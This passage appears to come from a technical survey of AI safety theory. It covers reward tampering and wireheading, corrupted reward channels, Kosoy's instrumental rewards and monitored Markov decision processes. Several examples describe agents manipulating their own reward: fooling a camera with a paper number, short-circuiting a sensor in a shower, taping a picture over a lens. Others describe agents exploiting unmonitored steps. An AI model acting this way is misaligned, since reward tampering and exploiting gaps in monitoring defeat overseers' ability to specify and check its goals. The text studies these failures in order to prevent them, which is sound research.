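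The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as a reward. Its past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can put paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It then receives the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis that rewards match the box. From then on it tries to control what the camera sees.

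The experiment could not have favoured the box, because the reward reaches the agent only through the camera. The experiment can also be worth trying when the agent thinks it will probably fail. Suppose the box shows 0.6 at every step and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 0.01. If the hypothesis is true, showing the camera a 1 would gain 40 over 100 steps, so the expected gain is 0.4. The agent will try it if making the card means giving up less than 0.4 in reward.

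The argument assumes that the agent takes both hypotheses seriously and can test them without risking much reward. Cohen and colleagues discuss several proposed ways around the problem, including agents that plan only a short way ahead and agents that imitate people, and raise concerns about each. Their argument does not cover an agent with a fixed utility function over the states of its model, because such an agent does not learn its goal from rewards.

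### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask what an agent can learn if its observed rewards may be systematically wrong. One of their examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In their model, the agent sees the state s but not its true reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It observes

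r_obs(s) = C_s(r_true(s)),

where the corruption function C_s can change the reward differently in each state.

If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the agent cannot learn the true rewards. For any world, there is a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − r_true(s) and the corruption function turns x into C_s(1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror world is C_s(1 − (1 − r_true(s))), which equals C_s(r_true(s)), the observed reward in the original world. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step.

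Suppose the robot can spend each of ten steps in the shower or the kitchen. In one world the shower is truly worth 1 and the kitchen 0, and in another these values are reversed. A robot that spends k steps in the shower earns k in the first world and 10 − k in the second. A robot that knew which world it was in would earn 10 in either. A robot that doesn't know must therefore have a regret, or shortfall from 10, of at least 5 in one of them. The largest possible regret is 10. Everitt and colleagues prove in general that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret a policy can have.

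The two worlds are interaction equivalent, so the agent cannot tell them apart by exploring. To make progress, the designer has to exclude some worlds or give the agent another source of evidence.

Treating the observed reward as evidence of the true reward, instead of as the goal, is not enough to guarantee low regret. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward is corrupt in only a few states, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even then, with as few as two corrupt states, a Bayesian agent that maximizes its expected true reward can suffer almost the greatest possible regret per step, as can an ordinary reinforcement learner. After visiting every state, the Bayesian agent settles on the one whose observed reward seems the best evidence of a high true reward, but that state is corrupt in some worlds that fit its observations.

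Part of the problem is that an ordinary reinforcement learner sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so the robot gets no evidence against the high reward it sees in the shower. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proposes "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can also learn about the rewards of other states. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

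Suppose all true rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one of the two rooms corrupts the robot's evidence. The ordinary learner observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Three possibilities remain:

- The observed rewards are correct.
- Both true rewards are 0, and the shower is corrupt.
- Both true rewards are 1, and the kitchen is corrupt.

With decoupled feedback, the robot receives information about both rooms whichever room it is in. If it gets a 0 for the kitchen and a 1 for the shower in both rooms, these must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both rooms to be corrupt.

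Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With q = 3, seven states are enough, because at most three of the seven observations can be wrong, so the majority must be right. Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human values could meet this condition, as could careful evaluations by a supervisor when the agent is back in a safe laboratory. Watching a person's actions may not, because they mostly provide evidence about states only a few steps away.

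The result assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it asks about. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor, but not for a supervisor who misjudges showers wherever the agent asks about them. If all the evidence is consistently wrong, the impossibility result applies again. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies human evaluators who see only part of the environment. Even if the designer knows which parts they see, their feedback can leave an ambiguity about the true goal that no learning algorithm can resolve without further assumptions.

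Without richer feedback, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilization, which means choosing at random among states with high observed rewards. If a fraction x of the states is corrupt, and their assumptions about an easy environment hold, the regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √x)². With one corrupt state in a thousand, this bound is about 0.06. Quantilization reduces the harm from choosing the wrong target, but it does not identify which target is right.

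### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter earlier tried to restrict what the agent may do, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has a prior C(u) over candidate utility functions and learns about the true one from its reward. It also has two ways to predict the reward r that it will observe in a state s:

- B(r | s) is the probability of r according to its model of the world, including any tampering with its sensors.
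- C(r | s) is the total weight of the candidate utility functions for which u(s) = r.

If the sensors work, the two should agree. The agent may take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. A state in which the sensor is fixed at 1 normally fails this test, because the agent is certain of a reward of 1 but only some of its candidate utility functions assign the state a utility of 1.

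The paper illustrates the test with a chess player that has two candidate utility functions. Losing is worth −1 under u₁, which has a prior weight of 2/3, and +1 under u₂, which has a prior weight of 1/3. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. Without the test, the agent's best plan is to lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. Only u₂ assigns 1 to a loss, so seeing a reward of 1 after losing makes the agent certain of u₂, and it values the loss at 1. The test forbids this plan because the probability of a reward of 1 is 1 under B but only 1/3 under C. Losing with a working sensor is worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

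The main theorem says that for permitted actions, the value of an action a reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), with the sum over all states s and candidates u.

The test makes the agent's expected later beliefs about u equal its present ones, so its objective no longer depends on the observed reward and it gains nothing by manipulating that reward. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually receives.

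Everitt and Hutter also simulated an agent with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: working, inverted, stuck at the lowest reward or stuck at the highest. The simulation used ten candidate utility functions. A reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the highest reward. In most versions of the simulation, the test limited the other agent to the states in which its sensor worked.

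The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. The designer also has to supply the candidate utility functions and make the two sets of predictions agree when the sensors work. In the simulation, two states with sensors known to work were enough to do this. The test can miss some faults, such as a sensor stuck at 0 in the neutral chess position. Since the candidates are functions of the model's states, Demski's rival target could be one of them. The test stops the agent from manipulating its evidence in the rival's favour, but it does not reduce the rival's initial weight.

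### Why the prior odds never change

So far, the right additional evidence could at least in principle distinguish the intended target from its rivals. But no evidence can change the odds between two interaction-equivalent models, μ and ν. After any history h that they allow, the sum over all candidates in Bayes' rule cancels, which leaves

w(μ | h) / w(ν | h) = (w(μ) · μ(h)) / (w(ν) · ν(h)) = w(μ) / w(ν).

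The last step holds because μ(h) = ν(h). The agent can rule out both models together, or become certain that one of them is true, but it can never learn which.

Under the 2^(−|q|) prior, a 100-bit program starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit program. If the two are interaction equivalent, the odds are still 1,024 to 1 after a million observations. If they made different predictions, ten observations that were each twice as likely under the longer program would make the odds even.

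The odds between interaction-equivalent programs don't affect the choices of an agent that cares only about its history, but they can determine the choices of an agent whose utility function, such as U(q, y), depends on the program as well as the actions. Suppose an agent of the second kind can press button A or button B, and a lamp in a sealed room never affects its observations. In the 100-bit program q₁, only A lights the lamp. In the 110-bit program q₂, only B does. The agent has ruled out every other program, and a lit lamp has utility 1.

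| Button | Utility in q₁ (probability 1,024/1,025) | Utility in q₂ (probability 1/1,025) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | about 0.999 |
| B | 0 | 1 | about 0.001 |

The agent presses A with great confidence, although it has no evidence about which button lights the lamp. Kosoy's example with the imperceptible reward has the same structure, except that the odds are equal. Higher stakes can also reverse the decision. If B lit 2,000 lamps in q₂, pressing it would be worth 2,000/1,025, or about 1.95, and the agent would press B.

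An onlooker would have trouble working out the agent's goal from its behaviour. An agent that presses A may believe in q₁ and want the lamp on, or believe in q₂ and want it off. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that without further assumptions, an onlooker can never identify both a goal and a model from behaviour alone, because many goal-model pairs explain the same behaviour.

### The choice of programming language

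The length of a program depends on the language. A language with a short built-in command for part of q₂ might shorten q₂ to 90 bits and leave q₁ at 100. The odds would then be 1,024 to 1 in favour of q₂, and the agent would press B.

In the theory of universal agents, choosing a language means choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program for any output by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. This usually does little harm to sequence prediction. The bound on the number of wrong predictions changes by only a constant, because the evidence eventually outweighs a poor prior.

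Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI, which must act as well as predict. For an agent that lives for m steps, they construct a machine whose programs begin with m bits that scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all these programs, the first m observations do not depend on what the agent does, so every policy is optimal. They admit that this machine is unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

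Their second construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy π that a computer can run. It gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and this environment has ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture of environments, deviating is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, per step on average. The agent will follow π as long as it expects to earn more than that by doing so. While it does, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so its belief in the punishment never weakens.

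Here the relevant evidence exists, but the agent has no reason to collect it. Leike and Hutter note that an extra tendency to explore can reduce the problem, since one act of disobedience could show that there is no punishment. Exploration would not help the agent with the lamp, because it cannot observe any effect of either button. That agent would need a reason other than evidence to prefer one machine over another, and Leike and Hutter know of no natural choice of machine.

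### Hidden variables that models must share

Two models can also make the same predictions while describing the world in different terms. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who held that a model's hidden (or "latent") variables are never anything beyond the observed variables and what the model specifies. If he is right, a goal defined by one model's hidden variables might mean nothing in another model.

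Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, find conditions under which a translation must exist. Alice and Bob have models that give the same probabilities to two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, but may use different hidden variables. Alice's hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Λ is known.
2. Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

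Suppose two villagers each write to the donor. Each correctly reports whether the net hangs over a bed, and adds news about their own health that is unrelated to the other letter. The donor can learn from either letter whether the net hangs. Once that is known, neither letter gives any further information about the other. Whether the net hangs is therefore a natural latent.

Bob's model may have no variable for the net. But if his hidden variable also makes the letters independent, its value must determine whether the net hangs. Given any value of Bob's variable, the letters are independent, so the answer worked out from the first letter is independent of the answer worked out from the second. But the two answers are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. So each value of Bob's variable allows only one answer about the net.

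Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Alice's variable can be translated into the terms of every such model only if it is a natural latent. Bob could use all of X₁ as his hidden variable, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ alone too.

If the conditions hold approximately, the results do too. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and records which side came up more often in each batch. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who knows the second batch has an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first batch's result. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that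 result.

In other cases there is no natural latent. Suppose each letter contains only a villager's answer about the net, and each villager independently has a 0.1 probability of being wrong. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a single letter reduces the uncertainty about the net from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the net does not meet the conditions exactly. No other variable does either. Every combination of answers is possible, so only a constant could always be worked out from either letter, and a constant would not make the letters independent. But with 200 letters, the donor could treat the first 100 as X₁ and the rest as X₂, and the majority in each batch would almost certainly be right. Wentworth and Lorell suggest the same approach for a biased die, splitting 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500.

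The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, and both of their hidden variables must satisfy mediation. Alice's natural latent is then a function of Bob's variable, but the reverse isn't guaranteed, because his variable may contain details that have no counterpart in her model.

Within these limits, natural latents offer some protection against an ontological crisis. If an agent adopts a new model that makes the same predictions about the letters and explains the connection between them, a goal about whether the net hangs still has meaning. Levine calls natural latents a first answer to the question of when models with the same predictions must share concepts. He also mentions a related theory, Eisenstat's condensation.

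Natural latents cannot settle which button lights the lamp. An exact natural latent is a function of the observable variables, so two models that agree about those variables also agree about the probability of each of its values. In the two-coin example, every observation from step 2 onward shows the result of the toss. The result is therefore a natural latent between steps 2 and 3, and both the early and the late model must contain it. No observation depends on whether the coin had already landed at step 1, and the theorem provides no translation for that variable.

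## Utility over what an environment would do under any policy

The agent with the sealed lamp pressed button A only because the program in which A lit the lamp was ten bits shorter. Kosoy proposes a kind of reward that rules out such goals but still lets the agent care about things it doesn't see. The reward depends on how the environment would respond to anything the agent might do from now on. A sealed lamp doesn't change those responses, so it cannot affect the reward, whereas a net over a bed changes them even if the donor never goes to look.

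### Building an instrumental state

An instrumental state is a complete description of these responses. Kosoy builds it up by the number of steps it covers:

- There is only one state for zero steps, because the agent has nothing left to observe.
- A state for one step gives the probability of each observation after each action.
- A state for n + 1 steps gives the same probabilities for the next step. For each observation that could follow each action, it also gives a state for the n steps after that.

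With two actions and two observations, a one-step state consists of two numbers, one per action, because the probability of one observation fixes the probability of the other. A two-step state needs 10 numbers: two for the first step, and two more for each of the four combinations of action and observation. A three-step state needs 42.

The average of two instrumental states describes what the agent would face if a coin toss had put it in one or the other. Kosoy's construction computes this average by multiplying each later state by the probability of the observation that leads to it. Suppose the donor can wait for the post and then visit the village. Her charity is again equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful charity always hangs the net and sends a photograph with probability 0.8, while a careless one never hangs it and sends a photograph with probability 0.2. For a visit after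 a photograph, the products are 0.8 · 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 · 0 = 0. Their average is 0.4, and dividing by the 0.5 probability of a photograph gives 0.8, the correct probability of finding the net. Averaging 1 and 0 without these weights would give 0.5.

Kosoy proves by induction on the number of steps that two instrumental states are equal exactly when no policy distinguishes them. If two different states give an observation different probabilities after some action, a policy that starts with that action distinguishes them. Otherwise, some action and observation must lead to different later states, and the same argument applies to those states with one fewer step.

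An infinite instrumental state is a sequence of states for one step, two steps, three steps and so on, in which dropping the last step from any state gives the state before it in the sequence. It contains the same information as an environment. Every hidden state of a POMDP has an instrumental state, which describes how the POMDP would behave if it started there. As the agent acts, the hidden state changes and the instrumental state changes with it, so the agent can influence a reward that depends on the instrumental state.

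### Why mixtures matter

Suppose the donor has time for one trip, to either a northern village or a southern one, and will see either a net or no net when she arrives. Her instrumental state has two coordinates, the probability x that she would see a net if she went north and the probability y that she would see one if she went south. The possible states form a square whose corners are the four cases with no uncertainty.

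| Corner (x, y) | Where a visit would find a net |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | In either village |
| (1, 0) | Only in the north |
| (0, 1) | Only in the south |
| (0, 0) | In neither village |

The centre of the square, (½, ½), is the midpoint of both diagonals, so it represents two kinds of charity. One tossed a coin to decide whether to hang nets in both villages or in neither. The other hung a single net and tossed a coin to choose the village. Since the donor can visit only one village, she cannot find out which kind she paid.

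This ambiguity would not arise if she had only one possible action. An instrumental state would then be a probability distribution over sequences of observations, which can be written as a mixture of definite sequences in only one way. So a designer could choose the value of each sequence freely, whereas with two actions the values of the corners constrain one another.

### The averaging condition

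An instrumental reward function R assigns a number to every infinite instrumental state and meets two conditions. The reward of a mixture must be the average of the rewards:

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p · R(μ) + (1 − p) · R(ν), for every p between 0 and 1.

R must also be continuous, meaning that if a sequence of environments agrees with μ more and more closely over more and more steps, their rewards approach R(μ).

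Kosoy bases the averaging condition on a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They showed that an agent whose preferences between lotteries meet a few consistency requirements values each lottery at the average utility of its prizes. The donor should therefore value the coin toss between both nets and neither at ½R(1, 1) + ½R(0, 0). She should value the coin toss between north and south at ½R(1, 0) + ½R(0, 1). Both lotteries put her in the same instrumental state. If their values differed, her reward would depend on something that no trip could reveal. So

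R(1, 1) + R(0, 0) = R(1, 0) + R(0, 1).

On the square, every reward function that meets the condition has the form c + ax + by. This rules out some ordinary wishes, such as wanting a net in at least one of the villages. The argument also depends on the premise that differences nobody could detect should not matter, which a person with a goal about hidden states may deny.

### Rewards as the expected results of experiments

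Kosoy gives a second definition in terms of experiments. An experiment consists of a policy π that can stop as well as act, and a rule r that turns the history at the stopping point into a number within fixed limits. The policy may make random choices, but it must stop with probability 1 in every environment. The reward of an environment μ is the expected result of the experiment:

R(μ) = Σ Pr(h | π, μ) · r(h), with the sum over all histories h at which the experiment can stop.

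Her Theorem 1 shows that the two definitions are equivalent. The expected result of any such experiment is continuous and meets the averaging condition. Conversely, for every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment whose expected result is that function. The results of individual runs lie between −2 and 2.

Suppose the northern house sleeps three people and the southern house sleeps one, so the donor's reward is R = ¾x + ¼y. No single trip can measure both parts. She can instead go north with probability ¾ and south with probability ¼, and record 1 if she sees a net and 0 otherwise. Her expected result is then R. If x is 0.8 and y is 0.4, R is 0.7. One trip gives only 0 or 1, but the average over many trips from the same starting state would approach 0.7. Kosoy's proof uses this method for any one-step reward. The agent tries each action with a probability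 proportional to how much its observation can change the reward.

Continuity allows the experiment to stop. Suppose the donor can keep writing to her charity, and the reward is 1 if she would eventually get a reply and 0 otherwise. This reward is discontinuous, because a charity that first replies to the nth letter behaves like a silent one until then, but its reward is 1 rather than 0 however large n is. If the charity never answers, a donor who keeps writing until she gets a reply will never stop.

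Both problems disappear if a reply to the nth letter has utility 2⁻ⁿ. Before writing each letter, she can toss a fair coin and stop with a result of 0 if it lands tails. If a reply arrives, she stops with a result of 1. She reaches the nth letter with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected result equals the utility, and on average she writes at most one letter.

The general proof also uses experiments of random length. Kosoy writes R as a sum of corrections, each depending on finitely many steps. Continuity lets her choose corrections that shrink fast enough, and the experiment picks one at random to test, favouring the larger ones. In the other direction, the averaging condition holds because a history's probability under a mixture is the average of its probabilities under the mixture's components. Continuity holds because an experiment that always stops is unlikely to run for very many steps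 in any environment.

### The paperclip box

An experiment can destroy the thing it measures. Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants paperclips. Clippy has a closed box containing scrap metal, mechanical arms and destructive mice. Levers on the outside control the arms, and sounds from the box give only hints about what is happening inside. Clippy can open a shutter to look in, but while it is open, the levers don't control the arms, which move chaotically and ruin the shape of the metal. To keep any paperclips, Clippy has to leave them hidden most of the time.

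A suitable instrumental reward is the number of paperclips that Clippy would see if it opened the shutter now. For a numerical example without the mice and the sounds, suppose one of two levers, A or B, bends the metal into 10 paperclips and the other flattens it, and each lever is equally likely to be the one that makes paperclips. The paperclips last until Clippy opens the shutter or pulls the wrong lever, and Clippy counts its reward after each of 100 steps.

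| Plan | Expected total reward | Expected number of paperclips seen |
|---|---|---|
| Pull A and never look | 500 | 0 |
| Pull A, look once, then pull the right lever and keep the shutter closed | 985 | 5 |
| Pull A and look, then keep alternating between the right lever and looking | 495 | 495 |

An agent that wants to see paperclips prefers the last plan. With the instrumental reward, Clippy prefers to look once, even though it then sees nothing for the remaining 98 steps. An agent that knew the right lever from the start would earn 1,000, so the regret is only 15.

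Treating interaction-equivalent environments as the same therefore restricts the donor's goals less than it first seemed to. Her reward can be the probability that a trip to the village would find the net over a bed. This probability depends on how the environment would respond to the trip, so it is defined whether or not she goes. She can have a goal about something she never observes, as long as some course of action from now on could let her observe it. But if a thief will take the net before she can arrive, and nobody will remember it, the net no longer counts toward her goal because nothing she does could reveal it.

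A poorly chosen experiment can also bring back the incentive to tamper. Suppose the donor has a camera in the village, and her reward is the probability that its next picture would show a net. She can raise this reward by taping a picture of a net over the lens. To avoid this, she needs an experiment that removes any tape before taking the picture. Such an experiment is possible with Ring and Orseau's delusion box, because the agent can always set the box to leave its observations unchanged. If the tape were permanent and the camera were her only source of information, no experiment could distinguish the world with the net from the world without it. The two worlds would have the same instrumental state, so R would have to assign them the same value.

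### Memory, and a guarantee of learning

Kosoy also defines semi-instrumental reward functions, R(h, μ), which depend on the interaction history h as well as the current instrumental state μ. They must be continuous and meet the averaging condition in μ. Suppose the donor cares only about the net in the village named on her receipt. If she loses the receipt and forgets the name, she may never be able to estimate her reward again. Because these functions depend on history, they are also flexible enough to justify any policy.

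Kosoy's theorem about learning uses a semi-instrumental reward. The agent can see which state it is in but does not know what the state is worth. Her example is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell the metals apart by sight but does not know which is heavier, and it can run an experiment to find out.

The theorem bounds the robot's regret per step, averaged over its prior. For suitable policies, this regret shrinks to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1, which means that the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future. There are three main conditions:

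- The experiment that estimates the reward must have an expected length below some fixed limit.
- There must be no traps, meaning that no mistake costs more than a fixed total amount of reward.
- The set of possible reward functions must not be too complex, by two measures of dimension that Kosoy uses.

The limit on the experiment's length holds, for example, if the influence of each further step on the reward shrinks by a constant factor. Learning is slower than with a visible reward. Ignoring a logarithm, the bound falls with the cube root of 1 − γ instead of the square root. If 1 − γ becomes a thousand times smaller, the bound falls by a factor of 10 instead of about 32. Kosoy did not prove a similar bound for POMDPs in general, where the agent cannot see its state.

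### Extending a reward from one model to all

An instrumental reward function applies to every model, because every hidden state of every POMDP has an instrumental state. An agent that replaces its model therefore does not have to translate its goal. However, choosing the function is difficult, since a designer will usually start with a single model and a reward for each of its states.

Suppose the donor's model of the two villages has only two states. In one, a trip to either village would find a net, and the reward is 1. In the other, neither trip would, and the reward is 0. The functions R = x, R = y and R = ½x + ½y all fit this model, but if she later learns that only the north has a net, they give rewards of 1, 0 and ½. If her model had included all four corners, her rewards might have broken the averaging condition, and then no instrumental reward function would fit them.

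Kosoy suggests choosing the extension that changes least from one instrumental state to another, but she warns that this will usually leave several candidates. In the donor's case, all three functions vary by exactly 1 over the square, so the rule leaves all three. Another option is to pick the reward function whose experiment has the shortest program, but the result then depends on the programming language. De Blanc had proposed a way to carry a reward from one POMDP to another, but Kosoy sees no reason why the result should meet the averaging condition. Kosoy and Appel's later theory, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, lets hypotheses describe physical states as well as computations, and the kind of physical state can differ between hypotheses.

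### Self-sacrifice

Some goals concern what happens after the agent can no longer observe anything. Kosoy gives the example of a bodyguard robot that can save a person's life only by blocking bullets with its body. It seems reasonable for the robot to do so, even if the bullets destroy it.

In her framework, interaction never ends, so the simplest way to model death is with a special observation that the agent receives at every step after it dies and never before. All deaths then lead to the same instrumental state, and R must give them the same reward. Suppose the robot is supposed to get 1 per step while the person is alive and 0 afterwards, and blocking the bullets would save the person with probability 0.9. If the reward for death is 0.9, the robot blocks the bullets. But it would value its death just as highly if it saved nobody, so it would destroy itself if the person had already died.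 If the reward for death is 0, the robot has no reason to block the bullets.

A semi-instrumental reward could use the history to assign 0.9 if the robot dies blocking bullets and 0 if it dies any other way. As with the history utility ũ, the designer would have to supply these numbers, because no experiment after the robot's death could estimate them.

Kosoy considers several ways to let the reward depend on what happens after the agent's death. In one, the agent becomes a "ghost" that still observes the world but cannot affect it. A prior that favours simple programs might include such a world, because a program that generates a camera's view of a room could continue after the AI watching the room has shut down. Different events after death would then give different instrumental states. She considers this arrangement fragile and unlikely to guarantee reasonable behaviour.

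She could also give up the guarantee of learning. The model could then have many "dead" states that all produce only the special observation but have different rewards, so the robot could value the person's survival directly. But this utility depends on hidden states that no experiment can distinguish, which brings back the problem that instrumental rewards were supposed to solve.

Kosoy's preferred direction is delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand decisions to an outside adviser and so avoid the traps that the adviser knows about. While the agent is alive, its reward must depend only on the instrumental state, and the agent needs a safe way to estimate that reward. The rewards for dead states can be anything. Kosoy thinks a regret bound is plausible in this setting but has not proved one.

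The agent will help the adviser shut it down if the adviser, when consulted, acts to do so and some reward function the agent considers possible would favor this. Kosoy also speculates that people who die for others are following similar advice from their society. This would not explain self-sacrifice by humanity as a whole, which has no such adviser.

### Monitored Markov decision processes

Other research takes the reward as given and studies what an agent should do when it cannot always see that reward. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe a household robot that learns from its owner's feedback. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no negative feedback, but the spill is just as undesirable.

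In this model, the environment generates a reward at every step, and a separate process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. For example, a robot might be able to switch on a sensor for a small penalty. The agent sees the states of both processes and tries to maximize the total reward from both, including rewards it does not see.

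An agent that treats a missing reward as 0 can badly misjudge what its actions are worth. In one example, it moves between three places, A, B and C, and can ask for monitoring without penalty. A round trip between B and C earns −1 one way and +1 the other, which totals 0. A round trip between A and B earns −10 one way and +2 the other, which totals −8. If the agent asks for monitoring only when it expects the +2, it counts the unseen −10 as 0, and the trip between A and B appears to be worth 2.

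Parisi and colleagues tested five versions of a standard learning algorithm on three small grids. The version that treated missing rewards as 0 walked over penalty squares without monitoring. The version that ignored steps with missing rewards learned to seek monitoring all the time. The only version that found the best policy on all three grids kept a running average of the rewards it had seen for each state and action, and used these averages when the reward was missing. They proved that this method converges to an optimal policy under three conditions:

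- With enough exploration, the agent can get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other.
- Every environment reward is visible under some monitoring conditions that the agent can reach.
- The monitor either shows the true reward or shows nothing.

Under these conditions, the agent can learn what an unmonitored action was worth by repeating it later in the same state with monitoring on. As with Kosoy's rewards, the agent can pursue an unseen reward because it could have seen it. It must also know which state it was in, as it does with a semi-instrumental reward. But Kosoy's experiments must end in every possible environment, whereas an agent waiting to see a monitored reward would wait forever in an environment that never shows it.

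An agent may have to give up some reward to find out what its goal requires. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which reduces its reward. Many exploration methods assume that an uncertain option has a high reward until experience shows otherwise. An agent that follows this rule walks to the nearer coin without pushing the button. It sees no reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate, and it makes the same choice again. The paper's method instead sends the agent to the state-action pair it has tried least, and does so less often as the number of tries grows. The method converges to an optimal policy if the agent can observe each reward under some conditions.

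If the monitor never shows some reward, Kosoy's definition excludes any goal that depends on it. The monitored framework still counts the reward, although environments that differ only in its value are interaction equivalent. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the agent assume the worst about such rewards. In the paper's example, one path leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see what the third path leads to, so it assumes a snake and takes the gold, even if the chest is there.

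But an agent that has never seen a reward cannot be sure that it never will. The algorithm in Kazemipour and colleagues reserves some attempts for trying to see rewards it has not yet seen. After N failed attempts, its upper estimate of the probability of seeing the reward is

1 − e^(−β/N),

where β is a constant that sets how cautious the estimate is. With β = 3, this is about 0.26 after 10 attempts, 0.03 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000, so the reason to keep trying fades but never disappears.

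With high probability, the algorithm follows a policy close to the best worst-case policy at all but a limited number of steps. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the chance of seeing the least often visible reward on a given attempt, excluding rewards that can never be seen. If ρ falls from 1 to 0.05, the limit becomes 20 times as large. In Kazemipour and colleagues' tests, the algorithm did better than the method from *Beyond Optimism* in 43 of 48 environments and about equally well in the other five.

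An agent can also guess the rewards it never sees from the ones it does see. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room where only the left half was monitored. A neural network learned to predict rewards using data from the left half, and the robot watered the plants correctly in both halves. The robot could not have determined from its observations alone whether plants on the right should be watered. It succeeded because the plants in both halves were alike in this environment and the network treated them that way.

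When Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the right half, the robot watered them about as often as the plants, although watering a cactus carried a penalty. In another test, the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 networks to predict rewards and chose policies that did well according to the most pessimistic networks in random samples of ten. The resulting robots watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about a fifth as often as a robot that relied on ordinary predictions, and watered the familiar plants slightly more.

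## What bisimulation adds and what it leaves out

Most goals about hidden facts do not need a description of the world as fine as bisimulation. Rewards that depend only on how the environment would respond to an agent's actions can express the donor's concern for a net she never sees and Clippy's concern for paperclips behind a shutter. Interaction equivalence preserves such goals. Bisimulation also preserves goals about whether something is already settled at a time when no observation could show it. It leaves out goals about properties that do not affect later observations, unless somebody adds those properties to the labels.

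### A coin that may not have landed yet

In both two-coin environments, the agent sees a blank at step 1 and the result of one fair toss from step 2 onward. In the early environment, the coin has already landed by step 1 but is hidden from the agent, with heads up in state e₁ and tails up in state e₂. In the late environment, the only state at step 1 is m, and the coin has not yet been tossed.

Suppose an agent wants the coin to lie heads up at step 1. In the early environment, this is true in e₁ and false in e₂. In the late environment, no coin is lying down at step 1, so the goal has no truth value in m until the designer decides how to treat it. The goal's expected value in the early environment is ½, while in the late one it is 0 if the designer counts the goal as failed in m, or ½ if the designer assigns m a value of ½. The agent's observations are the same under either choice and give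 no reason to prefer one.

Another goal avoids this problem because it is not defined in terms of the coin's position. Let p be the probability, given the hidden state, that the next observation is heads, and let the reward be |2p − 1|. This reward is 1 if the next result is certain and 0 if heads and tails are equally likely.

| Hidden state at step 1 | p | Reward | Probability in the early environment | Probability in the late environment |
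|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| e₂ | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| m | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The expected reward at step 1 is 1 in the early environment and 0 in the late one. Someone could have such a goal. For example, the donor might want her charity to have already decided which village gets the net, even if it would announce its decision on the same day either way. Bisimilar states always have the same p, so a description that treats bisimilar states as the same can still express this reward.

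This example requires p to be part of the hidden state. If p were instead the agent's own probability of seeing heads next, the utility would be an ordinary history utility, and the reward would be 0 in both environments because p would be ½ after the blank in each.

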